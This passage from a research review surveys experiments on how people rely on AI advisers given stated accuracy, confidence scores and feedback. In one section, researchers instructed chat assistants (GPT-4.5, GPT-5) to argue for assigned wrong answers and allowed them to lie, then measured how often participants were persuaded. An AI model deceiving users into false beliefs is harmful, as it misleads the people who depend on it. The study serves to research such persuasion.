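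Before each task, the researchers also asked people how one right or wrong answer would change this estimate. They used the replies to calculate how many cases each person's initial belief was worth, with the same arithmetic as in the 750-in-1,000 example. People's estimates then moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have. Estimates also carried over between tasks. Someone who finished one task with an estimate 10 points higher tended to start the next one 3 to 4 points higher, although the AI's accuracy on grammar was no guide to its accuracy on pictures.

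Participants in that experiment had no accuracy record, so they were holding on to their own guesses. The speed-dating participants had to weigh a figure someone else had given them, which may be easier to give up. Yin and colleagues' results therefore don't show that people generally overreact to a few cases.

### Confidence in a single prediction

Many models can also estimate the probability that a particular answer is right. This confidence score has an advantage over an overall accuracy figure because it can differ from case to case. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time overall, but 90% of the time on the half of cases where it is confident and 60% on the rest. A user who is right 70% of the time on both halves would score 75% by always following the model, and 80% by following it only where it is confident.

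Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, tested how people respond to confidence scores shown together with accuracy figures. They gave the speed-dating task to 1,224 people in eight groups. The groups differed in the model's stated accuracy (60% or 90%), its observed accuracy on the first 20 dates (55% or 95%), and its confidence scores (low, from 0.5 to 0.8, or high, from 0.8 to 1). For the next 20 dates, all groups saw the same predictions, and 16 of them were right. Participants also estimated the probability that each prediction was correct.

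The effects on the second 20 dates, in standard deviations, were:

| What differed between groups | Belief that the predictions were right | Switching to the model's answer | Reported trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence: high or low | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Stated accuracy: 90% or 60% | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Observed accuracy: 95% or 55% | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

Confidence scores had the largest effect on what people believed about individual predictions but almost none on whether they switched. Observed accuracy had by far the largest effect on switching and on reported trust. The stated figure had an intermediate effect on switching, increasing it mainly when the model had also done well on the first 20 dates.

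Even before people had seen any results, their beliefs about the model's predictions and their switching responded differently to the same information. Among those whose model would go on to score 55%, high confidence scores raised the estimated probability that a prediction was right by 7.2 percentage points, while the higher stated accuracy raised it by 2.7. The higher stated accuracy increased switching by 5.5 points, but the effect of confidence on switching was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

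Rechkemmer and Yin offer two explanations. People may switch only when their belief in the model passes some threshold, so a rise of a few points changes few decisions. Or they may have used the confidence score as a starting point when answering the belief question, since both used a scale from 0 to 1. In that case, the large effect on belief comes partly from how the researchers asked the question.

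Rechkemmer and Yin also worry that people were irrational to rely so heavily on 20 results and neglect the confidence scores, which seems too harsh. On the second 20 dates, the high-confidence models gave the same answers as the low-confidence ones, so following them more often would have gained nothing. The scores were also poor guides to which predictions were right. Across the 40 dates, the correlation between confidence and correctness was 0.64 for one of the four models, but only 0.18 to 0.28 for the other three, which could be due to chance.

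The experiment also leaves open whether people can use confidence scores to decide which predictions to follow. It compared groups whose scores were generally high with groups whose scores were generally low, but didn't report whether people followed a model more on predictions with higher scores. *Engaging with AI* (2025), one of two newer studies that come closer to answering this, found that showing the AI's confidence helped people follow the AI when it was right and resist it when it was wrong, whereas detailed explanations did not immediately change their reliance.

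*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) shows that seeing an AI's predicted probabilities can make people more willing to reject its answers, including correct ones. On a task called RAVEN, people who saw the probabilities agreed with 75.8% of the AI's correct answers and recovered from 37.5% of its wrong ones. For people who read explanations written by a language model, the figures were 84.2% and 16.2%.

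Which group would do better overall depends on how accurate the AI is. If recovering means ending with the right answer, showing the probabilities adds 21.3 correct answers per 100 AI mistakes and loses 8.4 per 100 correct AI answers. This is a net gain only if the AI is right less than about 72% of the time. In the experiment, all the groups with AI help scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences between them. People working alone scored 24.6%.

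### Understanding the figure is not enough

People might ignore a stated accuracy of 75% because they don't have a good sense of what it means. In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) tried to make the figure easier to grasp. They asked 281 people to approve or reject ten loan applications, first alone and then with an AI's recommendation. One group saw only the recommendation, a second also read that the AI was 75% accurate, and a third read both that figure and an analogy. The analogy varied by participant, and described the AI as about as reliable as a five-day weather forecast, the AstraZeneca Covid vaccine or the punctuality of French trains.

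Neither the accuracy figure nor the analogies changed how much people relied on the AI. Participants got 54% of cases right without the figure, 55% with it and 48% with the figure and an analogy. The AI was right in seven cases out of ten, so all three groups would have done much better by following it every time.

Analogies made the AI seem easier to understand only to people who knew the subject of the analogy. These people also found the comparison more useful, but they did not rely on the AI any differently. Some participants said the percentage alone was clear enough, and others knew nothing about French trains.

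He and colleagues then gave 248 new people all three analogies in turn. Participants were much more familiar with weather forecasts than with French trains (5.1 against 1.7 on a six-point scale), yet relied on the AI about equally with both analogies. A badly chosen analogy therefore probably didn't spoil the first study. But everyone in the second study saw analogies, so it can't show whether they work better or worse than a plain percentage.

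The researchers suspect that people overestimated their own ability to judge loans. This would explain why understanding the AI's accuracy better didn't help, but the researchers did not ask participants how well they thought they were doing. Or 75% may have been close to what people already expected. Yin and colleagues also found little effect from figures of 60% or 70%. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), a lie-detection experiment, people relied less on an AI when its disclosed accuracy was lower than they had expected, but not when it matched their expectations.

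In the first loan study, about half of participants' mistakes came from rejecting correct advice and half from accepting wrong advice, although the AI was wrong in only three cases out of ten. Together with the average score of 52%, this implies that final answers matched about 80% of the wrong recommendations but only about two-thirds of the correct ones. Perhaps some applications misled both the participants and the AI, which an overall accuracy figure could not show.

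Even a fuller description of an AI's accuracy may not change how people combine its advice with their own opinion. In an experiment in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 people each looked at 160 photographs and estimated the probability that the person shown was over 21. An AI then predicted whether the person was over 21, and participants could revise their estimates. About half of the participants knew how often the AI was right overall and how often it gave each answer for people over and under 21, while the others knew neither.

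Both groups revised their estimates in a similar way. They barely moved when the AI confirmed a confident opinion, moved somewhat when they were unsure, and moved most when it contradicted a confident opinion. For an AI of known accuracy, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence) usually calls for a larger change when someone is unsure than when the AI contradicts a confident opinion. If the AI is right 75% of the time for both age groups, someone at 50% should move by 25 points to 75%. Someone who is 95% sure that a person is over 21, and is told that the person is probably younger, should move by less than 9 points, to about 86%.

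### Judging a model by whether it agrees

Users who have no accuracy figure and never learn the right answers must judge an adviser some other way, which is hard to do well. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that without feedback, people's reliance on chat assistants didn't reflect the assistants' quality at all.

Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, suspected that people judge a model by how often it agrees with them. In their first experiment, 301 people began by predicting the outcomes of 20 speed dates, all chosen because most people predict them confidently. Three versions of the model matched the usual human prediction on 40%, 70% or 100% of these dates, but each was right on exactly 70%. Everyone then saw the same model predictions on ten harder dates.

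People switched to the most agreeable model's predictions more often than to the least agreeable model's, a difference of about half a standard deviation. They also thought the most agreeable model was more accurate, competent and reliable. They relied on it more both when its later predictions were right and when they were wrong, so judging it by agreement did not help them tell right predictions from wrong ones.

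Agreement does carry some information, but much less than people might think. If a user is right with probability *a*, a model is right with probability *b* and their errors are independent, they agree on a two-option question with probability

*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

The usual human answer was right on 14 of the 20 confident dates, or 70%. A user with that accuracy would agree with a 90% model on 66% of dates and with a 60% model on 54%. Over 20 dates, this is a difference of two or three agreements, which luck could easily reverse. If the user is right only half the time, the expected rate of agreement is 50% for every model. Judging a model by agreement therefore works best for people who are already good at the task, who need advice least. It can also mislead if the user's and model's errors are not independent, because a model that makes the same mistakes as the user will seem more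 accurate than it is.

In a second experiment, with 466 people, Lu and Yin revealed the model's overall accuracy on the first 20 dates, which was 50% or 80%. People then followed the more accurate model more, and how often the model had agreed with them earlier no longer had a detectable effect on this. When the stated accuracy was 80%, people whose model had often agreed with them still rated it as more competent and reliable, but they did not follow it more. Lu and Yin suggest that the figure also changed how people saw themselves. Someone who has often disagreed with a model, and then learns that it was right 80% of the time, has good reason to doubt their own answers.

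## Lie detection and classification: telling users how accurate the algorithm is and how accurate they are

A stated accuracy figure gives people a reason to change how they use an adviser only if it differs from what they already assumed. They usually compare it with what they believe their own accuracy to be. Suppose someone assumes that they and an AI are each right 60% of the time. They learn nothing new when told that the AI's true figure is 60%, even if they are actually right only 35% of the time themselves. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, by Haimanti Bhattacharya and three colleagues, reports an experiment in which something close to this happened.

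### Finding the honest contestant

The 545 participants read transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, an American television game show from the 1950s. In each transcript, three contestants claimed to be the same person, such as an army captain who climbed mountains, so a random guess would identify the real one a third of the time. The real person had to answer questions truthfully, but the two impostors could lie.

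Each participant read five transcripts and guessed who was real in each. They then learned that an AI had guessed too, saw its guess for each transcript, and chose whether to submit that guess or their own. Participants earned $3 if their final answer on one randomly chosen transcript was correct. The AI was right on one, two or three of the five transcripts, depending on the group. Half of the groups saw the AI's accuracy before choosing, as both a count and a percentage.

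| AI's accuracy | Disclosed? | First guesses right | Switched to the AI's guess | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 30.1% | 21.5% | 25.5% |
| 20% | Yes | 25.5% | 13.6% | 25.1% |
| 40% | No | 39.8% | 24.3% | 37.5% |
| 40% | Yes | 41.8% | 17.1% | 44.0% |
| 60% | No | 37.4% | 24.9% | 47.9% |
| 60% | Yes | 36.2% | 22.9% | 46.2% |

The switching column gives switches as a share of all transcripts, including those on which the participant and the AI agreed from the start.

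People who didn't know the AI's accuracy switched to it about equally often whichever of the three AIs they had. This raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points if they had the best AI and lowered it by almost 5 if they had the worst. Telling people the AI's accuracy reduced switching to the two weaker AIs by 7 to 8 points. People who knew that their AI was right only 20% of the time lost 0.4 points of accuracy by using it, too little to distinguish from zero. With the best AI, disclosure made no detectable difference to switching or accuracy.

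An AI that is right 20% of the time does worse than random guessing, so it would make sense to rule out the contestant it picks. Participants couldn't use the AI this way because they could submit only its guess or their own first guess.

### What people had expected

Bhattacharya and colleagues explain the results by comparing three probabilities: a person's estimate of their own chance of being right, the chance they expect the AI to have, and the AI's true chance. A person should switch to the AI if its chance is higher than their estimate of their own, using the true chance if they know it and the expected chance if they don't. Disclosing the AI's accuracy therefore changes a decision only when the expected and true chances lie on opposite sides of the person's self-estimate, or when one of them equals it.

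At the end of the experiment, participants guessed how many of the AI's five answers had been right. Those who had not seen its accuracy guessed an average of 2.7 for the AI that got one right, 2.8 for the one that got two and 2.9 for the one that got three. So they expected an accuracy of nearly 60% whichever AI they had, which was far too high for the worst AI and about right for the best. People's chance of switching was about 4 percentage points higher for each extra correct answer they credited to the AI.

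People gave these estimates after deciding whether to switch, so those who had switched often may have rated the AI highly to justify switching. To check this, the researchers ran smaller groups of about 30 people each, who made their predictions before seeing any of the AI's guesses and earned $1.50 for an exactly correct prediction. The groups' average predictions were between 3.0 and 3.3, so the high expectations seem genuine.

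Participants also overestimated their own accuracy. Their average confidence in their first guesses was between 60% and 66% in every group, but only about 35% of those guesses were right. So reading that the best AI was right 60% of the time gave them no reason to act differently.

But people who knew the best AI's accuracy had good reason to follow it much more than they did. They got 46% of answers right, and would have got 60% right by following it every time. If their errors were independent of the AI's and fell evenly on the two impostors, they would have disagreed with it on about 65% of transcripts. On those assumptions, they switched to its answer in only about a third of disagreements. They knew the AI's accuracy exactly, but overestimated their own by 24 percentage points.

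None of the three AIs did better than people expected, so the experiment can't show whether exceeding expectations raises reliance as much as falling short lowers it. In the speed-dating experiments, only the highest stated accuracy figures noticeably raised reliance, which fits the same explanation.

### Three advisers made from one model

The three AIs were really one system, built on the language model GPT-4, that identified the right contestant in 56% of 132 transcripts. To create an adviser with 20% accuracy, the researchers randomly drew one transcript from the system's successes and four from its failures. They built the other two advisers the same way from different transcripts.

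This mixes up the quality of the adviser with the difficulty of the task. The transcripts that misled the AI seem to have misled people too. On the worst adviser's set, 28% of first guesses were right, which is below chance, compared with 41% and 37% on the other two sets. A genuinely bad AI would also fail on easy transcripts, where people would be more likely to spot its mistakes but would lose more by accepting them. So the differences between advisers may not carry over to real AIs of different quality. The comparison between people who knew an adviser's accuracy and people who did not is more reliable because both groups read the same five transcripts, although five is a very small sample of the ways people lie.

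The evidence that disclosure prevented a loss is also weaker than it first appears. Both groups with the worst AI finished with about 25% correct answers. They differed mainly in their starting scores, which were 30% without disclosure and 25% with it. Nobody had heard of the AI at that stage, so this gap must be due to chance. The group without disclosure lost about one correct answer for every five switches. At that rate, the disclosure group's smaller number of switches would have lowered its score by 2.9 points, but it fell by only 0.4. Less switching alone would therefore have reduced the loss by about 1.7 points, and luck may account for the rest of the difference.

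In the smaller groups, who predicted the AI's accuracy first, disclosure did not prevent the loss of accuracy at all. People who then read that the AI was right 20% of the time still switched to its answer on 23% of transcripts, and their accuracy fell by 6.7 points. The researchers think asking people about their beliefs changed their behaviour. Perhaps people who had just predicted that the AI would get three answers right were reluctant to change their minds. With 30 people in the group, the result could also be due to chance. The finding that disclosure makes people switch to a bad adviser less often is fairly solid, but the benefit of disclosure for accuracy is uncertain.

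A published record would have protected these participants less, because the figure they read described the exact five answers they received. An accurate record of this AI would have shown everyone the same 56%, including people who were about to receive four wrong answers out of five. If the AI has a 56% chance of being right on each transcript, about one in eight users who consult it on five transcripts will get at most one correct answer.

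### Knowing where one is worse than the algorithm

People can use a single accuracy figure selectively if they know which cases they judge better than the algorithm and which they judge worse. Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to the algorithm*, gave psychology students both pieces of information. In most of their experiments, students watched a field of moving dots and judged whether some of them were drifting together to the left or right. In easy displays 20% or 25% of the dots moved together, and in hard ones only 1% or 2%. The algorithm was right 70% of the time on both kinds, and the instructions included this figure.

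In the first pair of experiments, 55 students classified mammograms as cancerous or normal and 32 judged dots. The algorithm's recommendation appeared automatically in some trials. On easy images, students were right about 90% of the time, so they must have overruled most of the algorithm's mistakes. On hard images, the recommendation raised accuracy by 13 percentage points for mammograms and 4 for dots. Students then reached about 60%, below the 70% they would have reached by accepting every recommendation.

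In the second experiment, 162 students had to press a key and wait one second to see the recommendation. In practice rounds, where they learned after each display whether they were right, they had scored about 94% on easy displays and those who practised on hard ones had scored 53%. With the algorithm available, they asked for it on only 8% of easy displays, but on 30% to 40% of hard ones. Half of the displays were of each kind, so the possible strategies compare like this:

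| Strategy | Easy displays | Hard displays | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 95% | 53% | 74% |
| Always ask and follow | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Ask and follow only on hard displays | 95% | 70% | 82.5% |
| What the students did | 95% | 61% | 78% |

The first row uses the hard practice score as an estimate of what students could do alone. By that estimate, they achieved about half of the possible gain from the algorithm.

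The students could work out this strategy because they had a fixed figure, 70%, to compare their own accuracy with. During practice, they scored far above 70% on easy displays and far below it on hard ones, and they could tell which kind they were facing by glancing at the dots. But the figure couldn't help them identify which of the algorithm's answers on hard displays were wrong. When they asked for help on those displays, they usually accepted the answer, whether it was right or wrong. On easy displays, where they could see the direction for themselves, they accepted nearly all correct recommendations and rejected more of the wrong ones.

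Students' direct experience of failing seems to have affected their requests for the algorithm more than summaries of their scores did. Students who had practised on hard displays requested the algorithm on 40% of hard displays, compared with 30% for students who had practised only on easy ones. Some students saw their accuracy on easy and hard displays after every block of 80, but this had no overall effect on requests. Among students who had never practised on hard displays, those who saw their accuracy requested the algorithm on 15% of all displays, compared with 24% for those who did not. Liang and colleagues suggest that these students used the scores to track their own improvement instead of comparing themselves with the algorithm.

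In the third experiment, all 65 students saw the algorithm's score next to their own after each block, and half also read that requesting the algorithm's help on hard displays could get them 70% of those right. Students given this hint still asked for help on only 56% of hard displays, compared with 47% for those without it, and the difference was not statistically significant. Requests on hard displays rose during the experiment while requests on easy ones stayed about the same, so students were still learning when to use the algorithm.

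The one-second wait may explain part of the remaining reluctance. Some students also told the researchers that they wanted to compete with the algorithm, and others may have wanted the practice. Liang and colleagues describe a similar result from an earlier experiment by Arkes and colleagues. Participants used a simple rule, which was right 70% of the time, to predict which students had earned honours. The instructions warned one group that people who tried to beat the rule did much worse. Most participants tried anyway and scored lower than the rule. They departed from it more often when they received feedback on their answers.

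### Early mistakes by an algorithm of known accuracy

The dot experiments also tested whether seeing early errors makes people use the algorithm less. Liang and colleagues examined the 73 students who had requested the algorithm on at least one easy display in their first 20 trials. On easy displays, students can usually see when a recommendation is wrong. Students who had seen a larger share of wrong recommendations did not ask for less help later on hard displays, and even those who had seen only wrong recommendations often kept using the algorithm.

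Liang and colleagues think that the stated accuracy prepared students for mistakes. This is plausible and would explain why their results differ from those of the 2015 experiments, in which nobody had read an error rate before seeing the model's forecasts. But every student in Liang and colleagues' experiments knew the 70% figure, so there was no comparison group to test whether it made the difference. The students also made a new choice on every display, and other experiments with repeated choices have found that people are quite forgiving of algorithms.

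This was a mild test of students' tolerance for errors, because many of the 73 may have requested the algorithm only once or twice, on easy displays. A student who requested it once had a 30% chance of seeing only a wrong answer. One error is no reason to doubt a stated accuracy of 70%, so students were right to disregard it. The test does not show whether they would have been as tolerant after 10 errors in 15 requests.

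### Correcting people who overrate themselves

Most users never practise on cases with known answers, and may have no idea how good they are. In the logic-problem experiment by He and colleagues, people who overrated their own performance relied less on the AI. The experiment also tested a remedy. Participants answered a batch of six multiple-choice problems, then four more, then a second batch of six. For each problem they chose an answer, saw the AI's and could revise their own. The AI was right on four of the six problems in each batch, but participants saw no figure for its accuracy. After each batch, they estimated how many of their final answers were right.

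In the first batch, 101 people overestimated their score. They switched to the AI's answer in 32% of disagreements and got 45% of problems right. People who estimated their score correctly switched in 53% of disagreements and got 61% right. He and colleagues conclude that overestimating their own ability leads people to rely too little on the AI.

Sorting people this way could by itself produce much of this difference. People estimated how many of their final answers were right, and those answers already reflected how much they had used the AI. Suppose everyone guesses that they got four problems right. Someone who always follows the AI and gets four right counts as accurate, while someone who ignores it and gets two right counts as overrating themselves. Overestimation would then be associated with low reliance even if people's opinions of themselves didn't affect how much they used the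 AI. Collecting ratings before any advice appeared, like the confidence ratings in the game-show experiment, would avoid this problem.

The remedy was a tutorial on the four middle problems. Half of the participants took it, and after each mistake they saw the correct answer and an explanation of why it was right and theirs was wrong. The others solved the same problems without learning the answers. Among tutorial participants who had misjudged their first score, the average error in their score estimates fell from 1.67 problems to 1.14.

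After the tutorial, people who had overestimated themselves raised their accuracy from 46% to 51%. They also took up correct advice more often when their first answer was wrong (36% of the time, up from 24%), though neither gain met the study's strict threshold for significance. Among those who had underestimated themselves, accuracy fell from 73% to 55%, and they took up correct advice less often (45% of the time, down from 68%). He et al. suggest that the tutorial may have made this second group overconfident, or put them off the AI by showing that it was wrong on two of the four middle problems.

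A simpler explanation is that people who do unusually well or badly on six questions tend to score closer to average on the next six. Most people who had overestimated themselves had low first scores and most who had underestimated themselves had high ones, so the first group would be expected to improve and the second to decline even without a tutorial. A group selected for misjudging one score will also probably misjudge the next by less. People who skipped the tutorial could have shown how large these shifts normally are, but He and colleagues left them out of the before-and-after comparison. When they compared the second-batch results of everyone who had the tutorial with those of everyone who did not, they found no significant effect on accuracy or reliance. The experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that correcting people's views of their own performance improves their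 use of AI, or to the worry that it harms those who underestimate themselves.

He and colleagues recommend tutorials that cover the strengths and weaknesses of both the person and the AI. The dot experiments came closer to this, because students practised on two kinds of display and knew the algorithm's accuracy on each.

### When a high accuracy rate helps only the human adviser

All these experiments tested only algorithms, so they can't show whether people respond the same way to a human adviser's accuracy figure. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023) compared the two in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*. They asked 410 online participants to imagine owning a house and to estimate its value from photographs and the prices of comparable properties. Some needed the estimate to decide whether to sell, and others to report the value on an application for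 a small business loan. Participants then received a second estimate from either a human estate agent or an online algorithm. Half read that 90% of the adviser's estimates were accurate, meaning within $5,000 of the sale price, and the rest saw no accuracy rate.

The average weights on advice were:

| Purpose | Adviser | No accuracy rate | 90% accuracy rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to sell | Algorithm | 0.53 | 0.65 |
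| Deciding whether to sell | Estate agent | about 0.57 | about 0.67 |
| Loan application | Algorithm | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Loan application | Estate agent | 0.58 | 0.79 |

The two approximate figures are estimated from the combined averages for both advisers, assuming equal group sizes. The accuracy rate increased reliance on both advisers when people were deciding whether to sell. On the loan application, it increased reliance on the agent by 0.21 and left reliance on the algorithm almost unchanged.

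Aghazadeh and colleagues had predicted this because people filling in a loan application felt more pressure to justify their estimate to others and would therefore examine the accuracy rate more critically. A rate of 90% also shows people that the adviser is wrong one time in ten, which they might hold against an algorithm more than against a person.

Other results suggest a different explanation. In a pilot study, people gave advice about the same weight whether its stated accuracy rate was 90% or 99%. If the visible chance of error had put them off, the higher rate should have led them to give it more weight. Even when people saw no accuracy rate, the algorithm had more influence on the loan application than on the decision to sell. In a follow-up experiment on the loan application, people whose goal was to be objective favoured the algorithm over the agent more than people whose goal was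 to be accurate. Perhaps people followed the algorithm because its estimate would look impartial to a lender, and evidence of its accuracy added little.

The evidence that the two purposes differ is also statistically weak. Aghazadeh and colleagues used one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. In the usual two-sided test, the combined effect of adviser, purpose and accuracy rate is barely significant (p ≈ .047). For the algorithm alone, the effect of the accuracy rate did not differ significantly between selling and the loan application.

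The experiment also cannot show whether participants followed the advice too little or too much, because the adviser's estimate was always 6% below the participant's own, whatever the house was worth. But if participants believed the 90% figure, they probably should have moved further toward the advice. For example, someone who first estimated $300,000 would see advice of $282,000 and, with a weight of 0.70, settle on $287,400. That is $5,400 above the estimate of an adviser that usually comes within $5,000 of the sale price.

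## Chat assistants that are always right, half right or always wrong

The advisers in the experiments described so far mostly gave a number, a label or a short recommendation. A chat assistant can also argue for its answer and respond to doubts. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, by Cameron Jones and four colleagues, reports four experiments on whether people notice over several conversations how good such an assistant is.

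### Five conversations

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. In one question, a canoe with a rock in it floats in a swimming pool, and participants had to say whether the pool's water level rises or falls when someone moves the rock into the water. It falls, but only 19% of people in a trial run got this right. Scores in the first two experiments averaged 49%, no better than guessing.

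Participants then discussed five of these questions with an assistant, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers afterwards. The assistant was an OpenAI language model, GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth. For each question, the researchers gave the assistant a right or wrong answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. They told participants only that they would talk to an adviser who might not always be correct.

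In the first four conversations, the assistant built a track record by arguing for the right answer in all four, in two or in none, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer, and the researchers counted how many people it persuaded. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others never did.

Each participant had felt sure of their answers to the first four questions, two of which were right and two wrong. Whatever its accuracy, the assistant agreed with the participant on two questions and disagreed on two. Lu and Yin had found that people without feedback judge a model by how often it agrees with them, but in this design the rate of agreement could not show how accurate the assistant was.

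The first experiment had 123 students, who all received feedback, and the second had 128, who received none. In both, the fifth question was one the participant had felt very unsure about, and the assistant was right for about half of them. The third experiment assigned 420 students at random to feedback or no feedback. Its fifth question was the one that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the assistant always argued for a wrong answer. These are the shares of people it persuaded in the fifth conversation:

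| Experiment and fifth question | Feedback? | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: participant unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: participant sure and correct | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: participant sure and correct | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

People who got feedback followed an assistant much more if it had been right before, but without feedback its record made no detectable difference. In the last row, the always-wrong assistant did slightly better than the always-right one, but chance could easily explain that gap (p = .35).

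### Who relied too much?

In the third experiment, 67% of people who had seen proof that the assistant had always been right gave up a correct answer for its wrong one, compared with 38% of people who had not seen its record. So although feedback protected people from a bad assistant, it made them more vulnerable to a rare error by a good one.

On what they knew at the time, most of them were probably right to switch. Feedback had shown them that the assistant was right four times out of four, and also that they themselves had been wrong on two of the four questions they felt sure about. In general, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. If a user is right with probability *a*, an adviser with probability *b*, and their errors are independent, then when they disagree on a two-option question

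chance that the adviser is right = *b*(1 − *a*) ÷ [*b*(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *b*)]

Suppose someone initially expects chat assistants to be right 90% of the time and gives that belief the weight of 20 observed cases. After four correct answers, their estimate is (18 + 4) ÷ (20 + 4), or 92%. With *a* at 55%, the chance that the assistant is right in a disagreement is then about 90%. Switching to the assistant's answer was therefore a reasonable choice, and it failed because the researchers had chosen a question that the assistant would get wrong.

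The 61% who followed the always-wrong assistant in the first experiment are harder to defend. Their confidence on the fifth question averaged about 21, which corresponds to a 60% chance of being right. After four errors, someone with the same starting belief would still put the assistant's accuracy at 18 ÷ 24, or 75%, and would have reason to follow it. But an assistant that is right 90% of the time gets four questions in a row wrong only once in 10,000 tries, so anyone who sees this happen should suspect that its usual accuracy doesn't apply. If they treat their starting belief as worth only five cases, their estimate falls to 50% and they should keep their own answer.

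People without feedback followed a consistently wrong assistant and got bad results. Most had no good way of knowing that it was worse than the assistants they used every day.

### Reliance that starts high

Most people followed the assistant from the first conversation, although Jones and colleagues had expected them to be wary at first and to rely on it more as it proved accurate. In the first experiment, where people received feedback, the share of people persuaded when they disagreed with the always-wrong assistant fell from 56% in the first conversation to 35% in the fourth. With the half-right assistant it fell from 77% to 54%, and with the always-right one it rose from 80% to 95%. In the second experiment, without feedback, there was no systematic change.

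The fourth experiment tested this more carefully with 386 adults recruited online. Some acted as human advisers, arguing for answers the researchers assigned, and the rest talked to one of these advisers or to GPT-5. Everyone who received advice also got feedback, and each adviser was right in either all or half of the first four conversations. When participants disagreed with their adviser in the first conversation, GPT-5 persuaded them 83% of the time and human advisers 50% of the time. After four correct answers, GPT-5 persuaded them 90% of the time, which was not a significant increase. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in chat assistants starts high and "is lost rather than gained".

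The first half of that conclusion is well supported, but the second may be too strong. In most of the first conversations behind the 83% figure, the assistant argued for a true answer, which made its task easier. In the fifth conversation, it was right only half the time. Among people whose assistant was equally likely to be right or wrong in the first conversation, it won 74% of disagreements. From that starting point, a perfect record raised reliance by 16 points and a half-right record lowered it by 19, to 55%. The groups were small and the researchers made this comparison only after seeing the results, but the comparison suggests that people can also gain trust in an assistant if their trust isn't already very high.

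Over all five conversations, people ended up on the assistant's side 83% of the time and on the human adviser's side 65% of the time. Both figures include conversations where the two had agreed from the start. The fifth conversation, where they always disagreed, gives a cleaner comparison:

| Adviser | Always right before | Half right before |
|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant | 90% | 55% |
| Another participant | 51% | 45% |

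A perfect record greatly increased reliance on the assistant but had no detectable effect on reliance on the human advisers. The two kinds of adviser wrote different things, so this result is not simply the preference for algorithmic labels found in earlier experiments. Participants weren't told which kind they had, although 94% of those talking to the assistant guessed correctly. The human advisers often knew little about the questions, and the assistant's messages were about four times as long as theirs. Even when arguing for the right answer, human advisers made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the assistant. One human adviser wrote that helium makes a balloon defy gravity. People who read a bad argument for a correct answer may reasonably attribute the answer to luck, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a good record would affect reliance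 on a human expert.

### A conversation or a bare hint

About half of the students in the third experiment saw only a one-line message from the assistant stating which answer was correct. In the fifth round, 17% of them switched to that answer, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation with the assistant.

With feedback, 25% followed the hint if earlier hints had always been right, and 6% if they had always been wrong. This 19-point difference is much smaller than the 46-point difference in conversations, but the effects are closer in terms of odds. A perfect record multiplied the odds of switching by about five for hints and about eight for conversations, and the experiment did not show a clear difference between these two effects. Jones and colleagues suggest that people treat an assistant's past answers as a guide to its next one, as they would with any signal, and that conversation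 makes the assistant more persuasive for separate reasons. If so, a published record should also influence people who read only an AI's answer, and more people will follow a well-argued answer than a bare one, whatever the record.

Unlike bare hints, chat assistants were more persuasive when they argued for the truth. In the 677 disagreements where the assistant's record could not distort the comparison, the assistant persuaded people 81% of the time when arguing for the truth and 71% when arguing for a falsehood. Jones and colleagues estimate that this gap grew with people's initial confidence, from about one percentage point at a confidence of 50 to 17 points at a confidence of 90. Hearing an argument seems to give people who know the subject a chance to find its flaw.

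Some of the difference arose because GPT-4.5 occasionally gave up a false position. On a question about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day, the model conceded in over half of the conversations where it had to defend the wrong answer. Without the conversations in which the assistant conceded, the overall advantage of arguing for the truth is not quite statistically significant (p = .053). GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations, so users of newer models may get less help from such concessions.

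People who resisted a false claim did not become warier of the assistant. In the third experiment's early conversations without feedback, the assistant persuaded people in 81% of disagreements when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. Yet people who had talked to the always-wrong assistant were no harder to persuade in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

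Even people who judged an assistant unreliable did not always reject its advice. In the first experiment, people rated the always-wrong assistant's reliability at only 2.5 on a seven-point scale, but most of them had just followed its advice.

These results may not carry over fully to everyday use. The first three experiments used students at one American university, and the fourth had no group without feedback. Participants weren't paid for correct answers, and five short conversations in one sitting are very different from months of use. The assistant also argued for assigned positions, whereas real assistants' mistakes are mostly unintentional, and they may defend them less persistently. Most importantly, participants experienced the assistant's record case by case and never saw a published accuracy figure, so the experiments can't show whether such a figure would have protected the people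 who received no feedback.

### Which errors people hold against an AI

Jones and colleagues varied how often the assistant was wrong, but not which kinds of question it got wrong. Language models sometimes fail at tasks that people find easy and succeed at tasks that people find hard. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) expected easy-task errors to put people off more than hard-task errors, because easy-task errors make an AI seem unpredictable.

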